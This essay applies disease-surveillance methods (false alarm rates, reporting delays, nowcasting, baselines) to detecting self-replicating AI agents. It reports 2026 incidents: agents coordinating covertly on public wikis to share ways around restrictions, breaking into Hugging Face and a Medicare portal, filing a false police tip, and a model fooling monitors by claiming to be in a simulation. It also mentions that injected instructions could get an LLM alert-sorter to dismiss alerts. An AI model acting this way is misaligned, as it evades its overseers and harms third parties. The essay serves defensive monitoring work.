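Most of the alarms came from harmless relatives of the tularemia bacterium that live naturally in the environment. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common these relatives were. The first large search for replicating agents could likewise turn up a lot of lawful automation and ordinary crime that nobody had counted.

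DHS did not regard the alarms as false positives, because the genetic material that the tests looked for was on the filters. The National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) counted them as false positives because no one had carried out an attack. The second definition is more useful for agents too. If an intruder installs a language model on a rented server by hand, a detector is right to flag the server, and the customer renting it would want to know. But the flag is still a false alarm about replication, because the model did not copy itself there.

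False alarms took up officials' time and damaged their trust. In August 2008, a tularemia alarm during the Democratic convention in Denver put Barack Obama's acceptance speech at risk. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that Colorado officials concluded there had been no attack only after six hours of discussions, some with the White House. Some local officials told the National Academies that they would be unlikely to give out preventive drugs based on an alarm alone, and would wait until people fell ill. Waiting would lose the head start that BioWatch is meant to provide.

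Alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 5 in 2012, then to none in 2013 and 2014. During this period the laboratories adopted a stricter cut-off and new tests, including some that could identify the harmless relatives. These changes probably helped, but GAO did not check how much of the fall they explained, and the yearly number had already varied between 4 and 31 without explanation. A stricter cut-off also generally makes a test less sensitive.

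GAO could not establish how likely BioWatch was to detect an attack. DHS had set no performance requirements to judge its tests against, and nobody can release live anthrax in a city to see whether the samplers pick it up. DHS now says independent tests have shown the system to be highly sensitive and specific, but BioWatch has no record of detecting a real attack.

DHS also tried to replace BioWatch with faster sensors and an anomaly detection algorithm, which would have learned to recognize normal air. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can resemble a biological threat to such sensors. DHS officials hoped the algorithm would reduce false alarms, but nobody had developed one for detecting germs in a city. According to the Los Angeles Times, sensors of this type detected small virus particles in only 8 of 168 attempts. DHS now says that none of its attempted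 upgrades matched the existing system at the same cost or less.

BioWatch is still running, at about $89 million a year. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, suggests that nobody wanted to risk the blame for shutting down a flawed system that might one day identify an attack. A surveillance system for AI agents could survive for the same reason. Before switching it on, its operators should therefore decide what sensitivity and false alarm rate would justify keeping it.

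### Ways to make more alarms real

The table applies several remedies to the original example, in which outbreaks are under way on one day in 1,000. The error rates are illustrative.

| System | Alarms that are real | Outbreak days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 8% | 90% |
| One stream, then a second test that confirms 95% of real alarms and 2% of false ones | 81% | 86% |
| Two independent streams that must agree on the same day | 89% | 81% |
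| Two streams that must agree, but share a cause of false alarms on one quiet day in 1,000 | 42% | 81% |
| AI triage that removes half the false alarms and no real ones | 15% | 90% |
| AI triage that removes 95% of false alarms and half the real ones | 47% | 45% |

A confirming test works well because it examines only the days that already look suspicious. The National Academies' *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015) explains that the screening test should miss as little as possible, while the confirming test should distinguish the germ from its harmless relatives. BioWatch had two stages of testing from early on, but the same relatives could trigger both. Even a good pair of tests needs regular updates, because scientists keep discovering new strains that can cause errors.

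For agents, the confirming test should therefore look for replication. An engineer could check whether one flagged server had sent model weights to another, or had logged in to it just before a model started there. Checking again for an unapproved model would also give a positive result for ordinary hijackings. Checking for replication takes skilled staff and may need the customer's permission, and a replicator can keep spreading until the check is finished.

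A provider could reduce false alarms without extra investigation by waiting until two data streams rise together, such as hijacked servers and abuse complaints. If each stream gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days and the two are independent, both will do so on only one quiet day in 10,000. But a busy criminal gang could raise both counts at once, and even an occasional shared cause like this removes much of the benefit.

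Complaints may also arrive days after the break-ins. If the provider accepts an alarm from the second stream from any time in the past week, the share of alarms that are real falls from 89% to about 54%, even if the streams are independent. Requiring both streams to agree would also miss a replicator that appears in only one, such as one that runs on home devices.

AI triage is attractive because staff are already short of time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to attack many targets at once, which would add to the alerts, and want AI companies to develop sorting tools with defenders and security researchers. But halving the false alarms in the example would raise the share of real ones to only 15%. Stricter sorting risks discarding real outbreaks, as England's experimental program did when it failed to identify nearly half the alarms that needed action.

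A sorting tool based on a language model would also have to read log entries and files that an attacker may have written, which could contain instructions to dismiss the alert. Attackers can exploit human sorting too. Axelsson mentions old advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An agent could deliberately set off false alarms for weeks before it started to spread.

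### What should an alarm trigger?

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do when an alarm goes off. The US military has used biological sensors in the Middle East and South Korea despite frequent false alarms, the Los Angeles Times reports. Troops put on masks and protective suits, then take them off if the alarm was false. Stephen Reeves, a retired general whose staff developed BioWatch's sampling technique, said soldiers can "live with an occasional false alarm" but the public can't.

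Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if p × B > (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the outbreak is real, B is the net benefit of responding to a real outbreak, and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm. This means that p must exceed C/(B + C). The table uses invented costs and assumes that each response would prevent $1 million of damage in a real outbreak.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Probability needed |
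|---|---|---|
| An engineer inspects the flagged servers | $2,000 | 0.2% |
| The provider stops flagged accounts from starting new servers for an hour | $50,000 | 5% |
| The provider shuts down all flagged accounts | $500,000 | 33% |
| The provider shuts down an entire data centre | $10 million | 91% |

An alarm with an 8% chance of being real would justify the inspection and the brief restriction, but not a shutdown. Most customers who lost their servers in a shutdown would have done nothing wrong, and some might be running a hospital's booking system or a payment service. If the inspection found one server copying a model to another, the probability that the alarm was real could rise enough to justify shutting down the accounts involved.

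The provider could therefore set a low threshold for investigation and a much higher one for disruptive action. The official in charge of replacing BioWatch described a similar sequence to the Los Angeles Times. If a sensor raised an alarm and handheld equipment confirmed it, he would "probably" try to close even Pennsylvania Station in New York, but giving people medicine would also require a laboratory test.

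*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on how long to wait before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal wastes effort when most are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is safer with a replicator that doubles every few days than with one that doubles every hour.

Even at $2,000 each, inspecting the seven or eight daily false alarms from 500 streams would cost about $5.6 million a year. A provider with a smaller budget could inspect only the few highest-scoring alarms each day, but it might miss a replicator's first alarms.

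## How late would the reports arrive, and what would the delay cost?

In the AI incidents of 2026, the first report reached the public or the people affected between five days and about eight months after the agents acted. A replicator that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month, so delays that long could do more damage than a poor choice of detection algorithm.

### Where the time goes

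Before an alarm can go off, someone has to discover the event and report it, and the surveillance system has to read the report and compare it with the baseline. Because each stage can be slow for its own reasons, Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, examined the stages of Dutch disease reporting separately. They found that reports arrived in time to help prevent hepatitis A and B, but too late for measles, mumps, whooping cough and shigellosis. A late report of hepatitis A can still be useful because the disease has a long incubation period.

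The delay in the final stage depends partly on how often the algorithm runs. The system described in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* ran every weekend on the previous week's laboratory reports, so a report that arrived on a Monday was not processed for most of a week.

### What a delay costs while copies keep doubling

Suppose the number of copies grows at a rate r per day, which is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Suppose also that reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, so that many reports arrive quickly and a few arrive very late. Of all the copies started so far, a fraction re^(−ra) da started about a days ago, and the system has heard about 1 − e^(−a/m) of those. Adding this up over all values of a gives:

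Share of cases reported so far = 1 / (1 + rm)

If the number of copies doubles every three days, the growth rate r is 0.231 per day. With a mean reporting delay of ten days, the system has received reports of about 30% of the copies.

| Doubling time | Share reported, mean delay of 1 day | Share reported, mean delay of 10 days | Share reported if every report takes exactly 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
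| 2 hours | 11% | 1.2% | Practically none |
| 10 hours | 38% | 5.7% | 1 in 17 million |
| 3 days | 81% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 days | 94% | 59% | 50% |

The exponential pattern leaves the operator less far behind than a fixed delay would, because some reports arrive almost at once. In the three-day case, the operator's count matches the true number of copies about five days earlier. If every report took exactly ten days, the count would be ten days behind. A few fast sources can therefore help more than modestly shortening the average delay.

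The reported share stays at 30% while the outbreak grows, so the reported numbers double as fast as the true numbers but are always too low. In the earlier example of a cloud provider with 20 flags a day, the CUSUM raised its alarm on day 7, after a replicator that doubled every two days had triggered 36 flags. If those flags reached the CUSUM with a mean delay of ten days, the alarm would come on day 11 or 12, after the replicator had triggered 150 to 220 flags.

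Splitting the delay into separate stages slightly lowers the share reported. If discovery takes seven days on average, reporting two and processing one, the share is 1/((1 + 7r)(1 + 2r)(1 + r)), or 21% for a three-day doubling time. The average total delay is still ten days, but fewer reports get through all three stages quickly.

A delay does much less harm when growth is linear. The Toronto worm added about 3.3 machines a day at first, so a mean delay of ten days would hide about 33 machines, no matter how long the worm had been spreading.

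### Estimating the cases that nobody has reported yet

When a system sorts cases by the date they happened, the most recent days always show too few cases because most of their reports haven't arrived yet. According to *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance with cumulative evidence*, counts can stay below the alarm threshold until most cases have been reported, so the algorithm detects the outbreak late or not at all.

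Ohio's COVID-19 alert system handled late reports crudely. It checked for at least five consecutive days of rising cases, by date of onset, at any time in the past three weeks. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (2021) explains that the state chose such a long period to reduce the effect of reporting delays. But this meant a rise from two weeks ago could count as current.

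Nowcasting instead estimates how many cases have already happened but are not yet in the data. The simplest version uses reporting completeness, the share of a period's final total that has been reported after a given delay. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* gives an example in which 90 of a week's cases have been reported after one week, 95 after five weeks and 100 after ten. Completeness after one week is therefore 90%, so an analyst with 180 reported cases for last week would expect a final total of 200.

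The estimate is much less certain for the latest days. Suppose a provider knows from experience that 60% of hijackings appear in its data within two days, but only 10% on the same day. If by Wednesday it has 12 reports of hijackings that happened on Monday, it would estimate that 20 happened that day, with a standard deviation of about 4. If it also has two reports of hijackings that happened on Wednesday, it would again estimate 20, with a standard deviation of about 13. An alarm based on Wednesday's estimate would have to allow for this greater uncertainty.

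Two research groups have built this uncertainty into outbreak algorithms. In *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* (2016), Noufaily and colleagues add up the cases known so far for the current week and several weeks before it. They then compare the total with the number that should have arrived by now if there were no outbreak, which they estimate from about five years of past data. In simulations and on test data, this method could improve on the rough adjustments then in use.

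Salmon and colleagues' *Bayesian outbreak detection in the presence of reporting delays* (2015) arranges cases in a table by the week they occurred and the number of weeks they took to be reported. The rows for recent weeks are incomplete, so the model estimates the missing counts together with the alarm threshold. The paper tests this method on simulated data and on the 2011 German *Salmonella* outbreak. The method improves on waiting for complete data, but it cannot correct for missing reports if, for example, the first 50 cases produce none at all.

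Nowcasting also needs a known and fairly stable pattern of delays. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) notes that delays may shorten when an outbreak makes doctors more alert, or lengthen when it overwhelms the health system. If a provider assumes that 60% of cases have been reported when the true figure is 30%, its estimate will be half the true number.

Reporting delays estimated during a new outbreak will look too short, because the slow reports are still missing. If the true mean delay m were ten days and cases doubled every three days, the delays of the cases known so far would average only m/(1 + rm), or three days, where r is the growth rate. An operator who used that average would conclude that 59% of cases had been reported, when only 30% had.

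The method transfers to computing when there are enough past incidents. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022), the raw counts of cyber incidents seemed to fall in recent months, but the corrected counts rose. There are only a handful of well-dated incidents involving AI agents.

### Five incidents from 2026

None of these incidents was self-sustaining replication. They are evidence about how long people take to notice misbehaving agents and tell others about them.

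| Incident | Agents acted | Discovery | First report to the public or those affected | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a German wiki | From 24 May | Moderator saw spam on 2 June; researchers identified agents in late August | 4 September | 103 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | 5 days |
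| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Date not public | 7 October | 81 days |
| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September | About 8 months |

Discovery was slow in several cases because the people who saw the first signs did not know what they meant. OpenAI's agents used a public wiki, DseWiki, to share answers and ways around restrictions. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting links on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up the spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

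The wiki was almost dormant, so any of the algorithms described earlier would have detected this from a simple count of daily edits. But nobody was running one, and a moderator who sees strange links has no obvious reason to suspect an AI company.

OpenAI also had signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorized message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty traced it to agents in a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not grasp the importance of the message board, and tests resumed on 7 July.

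The attack then grew quickly, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. METR found that more than 50 agents joined a new message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents active on the board were attacking Hugging Face. The attack grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had started, including new batches on 10 and 11 July, so its growth rate can't be used to estimate a doubling time for replication.

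Hugging Face was quicker, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its speed is encouraging for surveillance by potential victims, though Hugging Face has more expertise in AI than most of them.

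Other discoveries came only when companies searched their old records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found other transcripts involving internet access that the search had left out, and these contained the January attack. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider search also found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

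In one case, reporting added weeks to the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

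OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. The government announced the breach publicly on 24 September, 97 days after it happened (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

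It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the wiki incident, and the company has not said. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people who said that officials had known for weeks before the news broke on 4 September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. If employees had identified the agents by 22 June, OpenAI stayed silent for more than ten weeks. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

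A report can also arrive promptly and still reach nobody. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model filled in a form on a police website about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. Marking it as spam protected the investigation but also hid the evidence that an AI agent was filling in government forms.

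These delays may not be typical of a replicator. A growing population would leave more traces, so someone might notice it sooner. But Anthropic found the January attack in its own transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records. Nobody would have such records for a replicator that ran an open model on stolen machines. The five cases also exclude incidents that nobody ever found, which makes the usual delay look shorter than it is.

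### Volunteers as an early warning system

Most of what the public knows about the wiki agents came from people who went looking for them. Their searches were event-based surveillance, like the Wuhan doctors' warning, so they needed no baseline or precise case definition.

The researchers who found the wiki first considered where an agent might leave messages if it could only request web pages. According to Willison, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of website such requests could change. Its answers included old wikis, so they searched for those. This is a sensible way to find a new kind of agent activity because it starts from what agents could do rather than from their past activity.

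The search became much easier once the researchers had published their data. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher, was sharing more sites within a few hours. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used. Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, many of whom matched strings of text or usernames across sites. In outbreak terms, volunteers took a case definition from the first report and used it to find more cases.

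Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Others used access keys that people had left exposed online to request data from an FBI crime statistics site. Some of the activity came before or after the period given in the original report, so that report had understated how long the activity lasted.

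The volunteers' findings would make a poor data stream. A chart of newly discovered sites would have shown an outbreak in early September, when many people started searching, although the wiki agents had been busiest in June. Many finds were small and unconfirmed, and volunteers often couldn't tell which company was running the agents.

Automatic collection of news reports has similar problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that turns news about AI into incident entries, with summaries written by AI. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) appeared on the day the story broke, but dated the start of the incident to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dated the same case to spring 2024. Two days later, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026)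 combined it with the attack on Hugging Face.

An algorithm that counted these entries would have recorded three cases instead of one, and nowcasting would have estimated reporting delays of more than two years. A person would therefore have to merge duplicates and check dates before using such entries as counts. The monitor is more useful as a prompt for an investigator, who can ask other companies to look for the same usernames or text.

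Website owners and network administrators may see the first signs, as the moderator did who noticed the spam on 2 June. A public contact point where they could report such signs could have shortened the delay considerably if someone had checked it at weekends.

### Deadlines for AI companies and for countries

Laws can shorten the time between discovery and report. The reporting rules for AI companies resemble those for disease outbreaks, but the deadlines run from different moments.

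| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the company discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the company determines that an incident occurred |
| European Union's AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the company becomes aware of the incident |
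| International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) | When the country receives a report of the event |
| 7-1-7 target | 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify authorities, 7 days to complete the early response | When the outbreak begins |

Nolan's article on the wiki gives the European reporting limits as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. These limits come from the code of practice, while the Act only requires companies to report "without undue delay". The deadline most relevant to replication is the code's five-day limit for serious security breaches, which include a model copying its own weights out of a company's control.

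A reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. California's definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developers in ways that substantially increase catastrophic risk. A replicator that spread without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might not be covered. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the wiki and Hugging Face incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

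Reports to a regulator may also stay confidential, in which case other companies can't use them to look for the same agent. California will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an alert standard that would be more useful for surveillance because it covers how soon a public warning should appear.

The larger weakness is that none of the AI deadlines limits how long discovery can take. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have moved the report up two weeks, to 27 August. But 54 days had already passed by the time OpenAI recorded the breach, and a company that looked less carefully would have had even longer to report.

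The 7-1-7 target does include discovery. Public health experts proposed it in 2021 to help countries find out which part of their response was slow. Countries face no penalty for missing the target, and they often miss it. Bochner and colleagues, in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target* (2023), checked 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries detected 54% within seven days and notified authorities of 71% within one day, but met all three parts of the target for only 27%.

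Detection time varies greatly between diseases. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* reports that countries in WHO's African region detected outbreaks of cholera, dengue and yellow fever in less than three days. Influenza took eight days, meningitis nine and Marburg virus disease 18, though some of these figures may rest on a single outbreak. Countries reported most outbreaks to the next level within a day, which suggests that reporting an outbreak is often easier than recognising it.

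By the same standard, Hugging Face detected its break-in within seven days. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, but informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Detection and notification of the Medicare breach were both weeks later than their targets, and the January attack was detected months late.

Even full compliance with 7-1-7 would be too slow for a fast replicator. A population that doubled every three days would grow about sixfold during the eight days allowed for detection and notification, and 32-fold by the end of the response. One that doubled every ten hours would double 19 times in the first eight days, turning one copy into more than 500,000 if it found enough machines.

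### A halt in 35 seconds

Companies can act much faster on their own computers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Even a replicator that doubled every 50 minutes would grow by less than 1% in that time.

This is a large improvement on July 2026, when OpenAI shut down the relevant models in stages. It began disabling the security test on 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the main model's family, and found and stopped another version on 29 July.

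However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and had traced it to the right test, but they decided to let the test continue, so a faster halt would have made no difference. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its four incidents and can block it, which removes part of the wait for a human decision. Its other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

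The halt also works only on jobs that OpenAI runs. It could stop copies that call an OpenAI model if the company knew which requests came from those copies, but it couldn't stop a copy running an open model on a stolen server. Someone would have to find the server, contact its owner or cloud provider and persuade them to act. Even getting an email read can be slow, as the Medicare email went unread for almost 36 hours.

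## Can there be a baseline when lawful agent use keeps changing?

A baseline is possible, but a provider would have to re-estimate it constantly. Even then, in a large data stream, the baseline's error could exceed chance variation. Lawful AI traffic has recently grown by roughly 10% a month, so last week's average is too low for this week. Health agencies faced a similar problem when COVID-19 changed how people used hospitals. Google's attempt to track influenza through web searches failed partly because the searches kept changing.

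### How fast is lawful use growing?

Companies that protect websites from automated visitors publish some of the most useful measurements. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that one of them, Human Security, found that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, a rise of a little under 10% a month. Traffic from agents that browse for a user grew especially fast but was still a tiny share of the total. Another company, DataDome, measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, or about 12% a month (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

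Some kinds of activity are growing much faster. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, or about 41% a month. An operator who counted suspicious logins would have had to separate attacks from this growth. Most websites could not have helped with that, since 65% of the 21,491 sites that DataDome tested let all ten of its test bots through.

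A single company can also change the total amount of AI bot traffic. If Pogorelec's headline is right that half of this traffic comes from Meta, the total would fall by a tenth overnight if Meta crawled a fifth less.

Different definitions of automated traffic make the trend harder to measure. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) used data from the internet company Cloudflare to put automated traffic at 30.5% of all web traffic in the first quarter of 2026. In June, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (Tech Times, 2026) reported a Cloudflare figure of 57.5%, but that was a share of requests to web content. A chart joining the two figures would show a near doubling within months, some of which might come only from the change of definition.

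Even people with excellent data have underestimated the growth of bot traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, first expected bot traffic to surpass human traffic at the end of 2027, then revised his forecast to early 2027, according to FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026). It had happened by June 2026.

The mix of traffic is changing too. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that crawlers collecting training data made 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than a third of crawler activity came from programs that serve several purposes, so website owners couldn't tell what a particular visit was for.

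All these figures describe web traffic, and a provider's counts of hijacked servers or stolen keys could grow at different rates. The figures also cover months at a time, which smooths out any sudden jump after a product release.

### When drift outweighs chance

Suppose a data stream records 20,000 events, such as new servers starting to run a language model, each day and grows by 10% a month. C2, the method with a seven-day baseline and a two-day gap, compares today's count with an average centred on six days ago. The stream grows by about 1.9% in six days, so today's count is about 380 events above the baseline average even though nothing is spreading. Chance variation is smaller, with a Poisson standard deviation of about 141 events.

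Growth also spreads out the seven baseline counts, which raises C2's estimate of the standard deviation to nearly 200 and prevents some false alarms. C2 would still raise a false alarm on about one day in six, compared with one in 65 without growth. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline and the settings used earlier (k = 0.5 and h = 4) would do worse, raising an alarm on the fifth day of growth and then staying above its threshold.

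| Events per day | Excess caused by growth | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 38 | 45 |
| 20,000 | 380 | 141 |
| 2,000,000 | 38,000 | 1,414 |

Drift hardly matters in a small stream, but it exceeds chance variation above about 2,800 events a day. Pooling data from more companies reduces chance variation but not drift. If 100 companies combined their streams of 20,000 events each, chance variation would fall from 0.7% of the total to 0.07%, but the excess caused by growth would still be 1.9%.

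A product launch could cause a larger error. If a popular new coding agent raised the count by 10% overnight, the extra 2,000 events would put it about 14 standard deviations above the expected count. Any algorithm would raise an alarm, and the operator would have to find out whether the launch explained the whole rise.

### The failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how a baseline can fail when the activity behind the data changes. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate doctor visits for flu-like illness from web searches. Engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with official figures from past years and kept the 45 that matched best.

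The match was excellent for the years they used, but it did not last. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with ten seasons of official data. In spring 2009, during the first wave of a new influenza pandemic, Flu Trends registered only 3% of the excess illness in the United States.

Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). Applied retrospectively, the new version registered 94% of the excess illness that the old one had missed. But it later overestimated illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate of excess illness was 2.7 times the official figure, and it put the start of the epidemic eight weeks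 too early.

One cause was the way Google chose the searches. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to match, many searches were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers removed some obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, a winter sport. But the original model still partly detected winter instead of influenza, so it was badly suited to a pandemic that began in spring.

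Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes probably increased searches about influenza without any increase in illness. Alarming news coverage may have added to the error in 2012–13, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Olson and colleagues also point to differences between epidemics, such as the ages of those who fell ill.

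AI companies could cause the same problem for agent surveillance. If a coding tool began launching several helper agents for every task, a count of agents started by other agents would jump. The people running the surveillance might not know about the change, because companies release many small updates without announcing them.

Flu Trends was still useful when combined with slower data. Three-week-old official figures predicted current illness better than Flu Trends did, but combining the two cut Flu Trends' average error by more than half. An agent surveillance system could similarly use slow but reliable confirmed investigations to keep correcting a fast automated count.

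### How COVID-19 changed health baselines

In March 2020 the UK government told people to avoid non-essential contact, and visits to emergency departments fell sharply. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (Elliot, Harcourt and colleagues, 2020) describes how this made percentages misleading. Because other patients stayed away, the share of visits for acute respiratory infections rose dramatically, although the number of such patients hardly changed. The share of visits by heart patients stayed steady, which hid a seriously concerning fall of almost half in their number. The English surveillance team switched from percentages to counts.

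New medical codes disrupted other data streams. When staff on the national health helpline could record a call as possible COVID-19, they recorded fewer calls as cough. If a security company added an "AI agent" label to its software, counts in its older categories could fall in the same way, because some cases would move to the new label.

The falls were also hard to interpret. *Describing the indirect impact of COVID-19 on healthcare utilisation* concludes that, for some conditions, they reflected both a likely true decrease in illness and a change in people's willingness to seek care. *The Evolving Nature of Syndromic Surveillance During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Massachusetts* (Willis, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an algorithm that looked for COVID-like illness in medical records tracked confirmed cases through spring and summer 2020 but missed the rise in late autumn. A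 data stream that works for six months can therefore stop working without any obvious fault.

England's experience with the Farrington method is more encouraging. The usual version relies on five years of weekly data, so it was of little use for a new and fast-moving disease. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a baseline of only 42 days, from 15 to 56 days before the current date. It produced daily reports for 316 local areas. In areas that averaged 216 cases a day, its typical error was about 40 cases when forecasting one day ahead and 103 when forecasting 14 days ahead.

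Eight weeks of data can support a usable baseline even in unstable conditions, but Simms and colleagues could not measure how many real rises the method detected or how quickly, because nobody knew exactly when and where the rises had occurred.

### Trend terms, control streams and resets

The most direct way to correct for drift is to include it in the forecast. Zareie and colleagues explain that the improved Farrington method always fits a trend unless the data are very sparse. In the example of 20,000 events a day, a trend fitted to 42 days of steady growth would predict today's expected count with a standard error of about 70 events, so the 380-event error would largely disappear.

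The forecast works only if growth stays steady. If monthly growth had risen from 10% to 15% two weeks ago, today's count would be about 420 events, or 2.7 standard deviations, above the forecast. The count would probably trigger an alarm within days, even if the whole increase came from lawful use of a popular product.

A trend term can also hide a real outbreak by treating its growth as part of the baseline. A steady rise in a disease over five years often reflects better testing or reporting, so it makes sense to remove the trend. Simms and colleagues note that a rise over a few weeks is more likely to reflect the disease itself, so they published the estimated growth rate alongside the alarms. Publishing it would be sensible for agents too.

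Giving less weight to unusually high past counts, as the Farrington method does, helps less. According to Zareie and colleagues, this reduces the influence of past outbreaks but doesn't remove it, and more of it remains when there have been many outbreaks. The weighting offers little protection against slow growth, since no single day stands out. After a product launch, it could even delay the baseline's adjustment, because the method would at first treat the new normal counts as outliers.

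Another option is to compare the stream with a control, a second stream that should rise with lawful use but not with an outbreak. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes how New York City's health department has used total emergency visits this way. A cloud provider could divide its count of suspicious servers by its count of all new servers. If both counts grew by 10% a month, the ratio would stay level.

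A poor control can produce misleading warnings. Simms and colleagues originally adjusted COVID-19 cases for the number of tests. When English secondary schools began regular testing in March 2021, the number of tests surged and the share of positive results fell. About a week later the surge passed, the share rose again, and more areas received a red warning, even though the change came mainly from the testing. The team then stopped adjusting for tests and used case counts alone.

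The same thing could happen if a provider's lawful business shrank. If the number of new servers fell by 20% and the number of suspicious ones stayed the same, the ratio would rise by 25%, and the provider might spend days looking for an outbreak when it had only lost customers.

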